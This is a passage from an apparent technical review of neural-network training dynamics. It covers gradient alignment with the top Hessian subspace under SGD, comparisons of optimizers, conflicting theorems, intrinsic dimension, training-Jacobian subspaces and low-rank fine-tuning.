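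Batch noise keeps the gradient pointing mostly along x, the steep direction. Song and colleagues split this loss into two "examples" by adding and subtracting 100xy, and each step uses one at random. With a step size of 0.0001, each step shrinks x by a tenth, and the random term pushes it away again by 0.01y. The two effects balance when the typical size of x is about 0.023y, which is 0.011 at y = 0.5. After that, steps along x undo the noise of earlier steps and make no net progress, while y shrinks by a factor of e every 10,000 steps. The argument from η|g|² leaves out this balance.

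Removing the noise tests this explanation. When Song and colleagues switched from random batches to the whole training set, the alignment with the top subspace quickly vanished, and it returned as soon as they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path. The alignment should also depend on the step size. In the valley, the squared gradient along x is about 500 times that along y, and a step size a hundred times smaller would reduce that ratio to about 5. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) studies this dependence.

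Even without noise, the alignment returns when the steps are large. Each step increases the error along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. With large steps, the largest eigenvalue rises during training until it hovers around this limit, and the weights then oscillate across the valley. Here too, training stalled when updates were restricted to the top subspace and continued when they were restricted to the directions outside it.

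Song and colleagues also measured how far different optimizers move along the gradient in each part of the space, relative to the length of the gradient there. These are averages over the first 1,000 steps of the transformer, with full batches:

| Optimizer | Effective step size in the top subspace | Effective step size outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
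| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

Training was faster when the effective step outside the top subspace was larger. Momentum increases this effective step. At the usual setting of 0.9, steps that keep the same direction add up to as much as ten times a single step, while steps that alternate in direction largely cancel.

### Later tests and conflicting theorems

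Two papers confirm the main result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) again found that switching to the top subspace stops progress. It also trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the top subspace left out from the first step. When these runs were stable, they often matched or beat ordinary training, but they frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the parts of the update inside and outside the top subspace separately after 4,000 steps. The speed of convergence depended markedly on the size of the outside part and hardly at all on the size of the inside part.

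The divergence shows that the stiff directions matter for stability. Song and colleagues noticed that the largest eigenvalue rises faster when training leaves out the top subspace. Without corrections along the stiff directions, the weights can drift into regions where the curvature is too high for the step size.

*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's squared length instead of by curvature, and keeps the smallest set whose shares add up to at least a chosen total. With full-batch descent in the valley, the gradient soon points along the floor, so this rule would select the useful direction y. With noisy batches it would select x, so the rule has the problem that Song and colleagues found unless the gradient is nearly free of noise.

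Some theorems seem to contradict the experiments. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) states that the gradient eventually lies entirely in the span of the Hessian's leading eigenvectors, because its other components shrink. But on a plain quadratic loss, the gradient's stiff components shrink fastest and leave the sloppy ones. Song and colleagues observed the same in experiments with full-batch gradient descent and small steps. The theorem can hold only under conditions that exclude such cases.

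Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, studied networks with one or two layers that learn to tell apart several clusters of inputs in a high-dimensional space. They proved that the path of training and the outlying eigenvectors of the Hessian align with the same low-dimensional subspace. This is consistent with the stalled training of Song and colleagues, because in such data the cluster centres contain everything there is to learn. Photographs and sentences also have structure outside the few directions that separate the class averages, and this structure helps to classify them.

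The valley also agrees with the linear theory of training, in which the error that remains after the early steps lies in the less stiff directions. The result of Song and colleagues doesn't imply that a network needs most of its weight space, because they removed at most ten directions and left the eleventh eigenvector and all those after it. Their result is therefore not evidence against the 2,400 or so directions that Yang and colleagues counted in their MNIST network.

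### Training in a fixed small subspace

In another kind of experiment, a modest number of directions does prove to be enough. The experimenter starts from random weights, chooses n directions in weight space before training, and adjusts only the n coordinates along them. The smallest n that gives good results is often called the *intrinsic dimension* of the problem. Li and colleagues did this in 2018 with random directions.

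*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses the same construction with directions taken from the *training Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. Its singular values show whether training amplifies a small change in the starting weights, shrinks it or leaves it as it was. The tests restricted a small network to directions of each type:

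| Effect of training on a small change | Directions needed for effective training |
|---|---|
| Shrinks it | about 300 |
| Amplifies it | about 1,000 |
| Leaves it almost unchanged | about 4,000 |

Training restricted to about 750 of the amplified directions, or about 1,000 of the shrunken ones, reached a final test loss close to that of unrestricted training. The directions that training leaves unchanged were nearly useless. The literature calls these directions "the bulk", but it uses the same name for a different group, the directions outside the top Hessian subspace.

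A linear model partly explains why a few hundred fixed random directions can be enough when the ten stiffest are not. A random step in weight space moves the predictions mostly along the stiff directions of prediction space, because those have the largest eigenvalues. If the spectrum is steep, n random directions in weight space can therefore reach nearly everything that the n stiffest can. The smallest workable n is then roughly the effective dimension at the desired accuracy, however many weights the model has. Success in a random subspace is evidence about how many constraints the data impose, but it does not show which weights or directions are important, since another random choice would work as well.

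Low-rank fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task by training only a correction to each weight matrix, where the correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. When such a correction is good enough, the new task can be learned by adjusting relatively few numbers. But the original model was trained without this restriction, so the result doesn't show how many directions the original training needed.

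All these restrictions apply to weights, and their results do not carry over directly to predictions. Mao and colleagues point out that the Jacobian relating changes in weights to changes in predictions can rotate during training, so weights that stay in a flat low-dimensional subspace can produce predictions that do not stay in one. In the PNAS study, networks with different starting weights shared their leading directions in prediction space but not in weight space.
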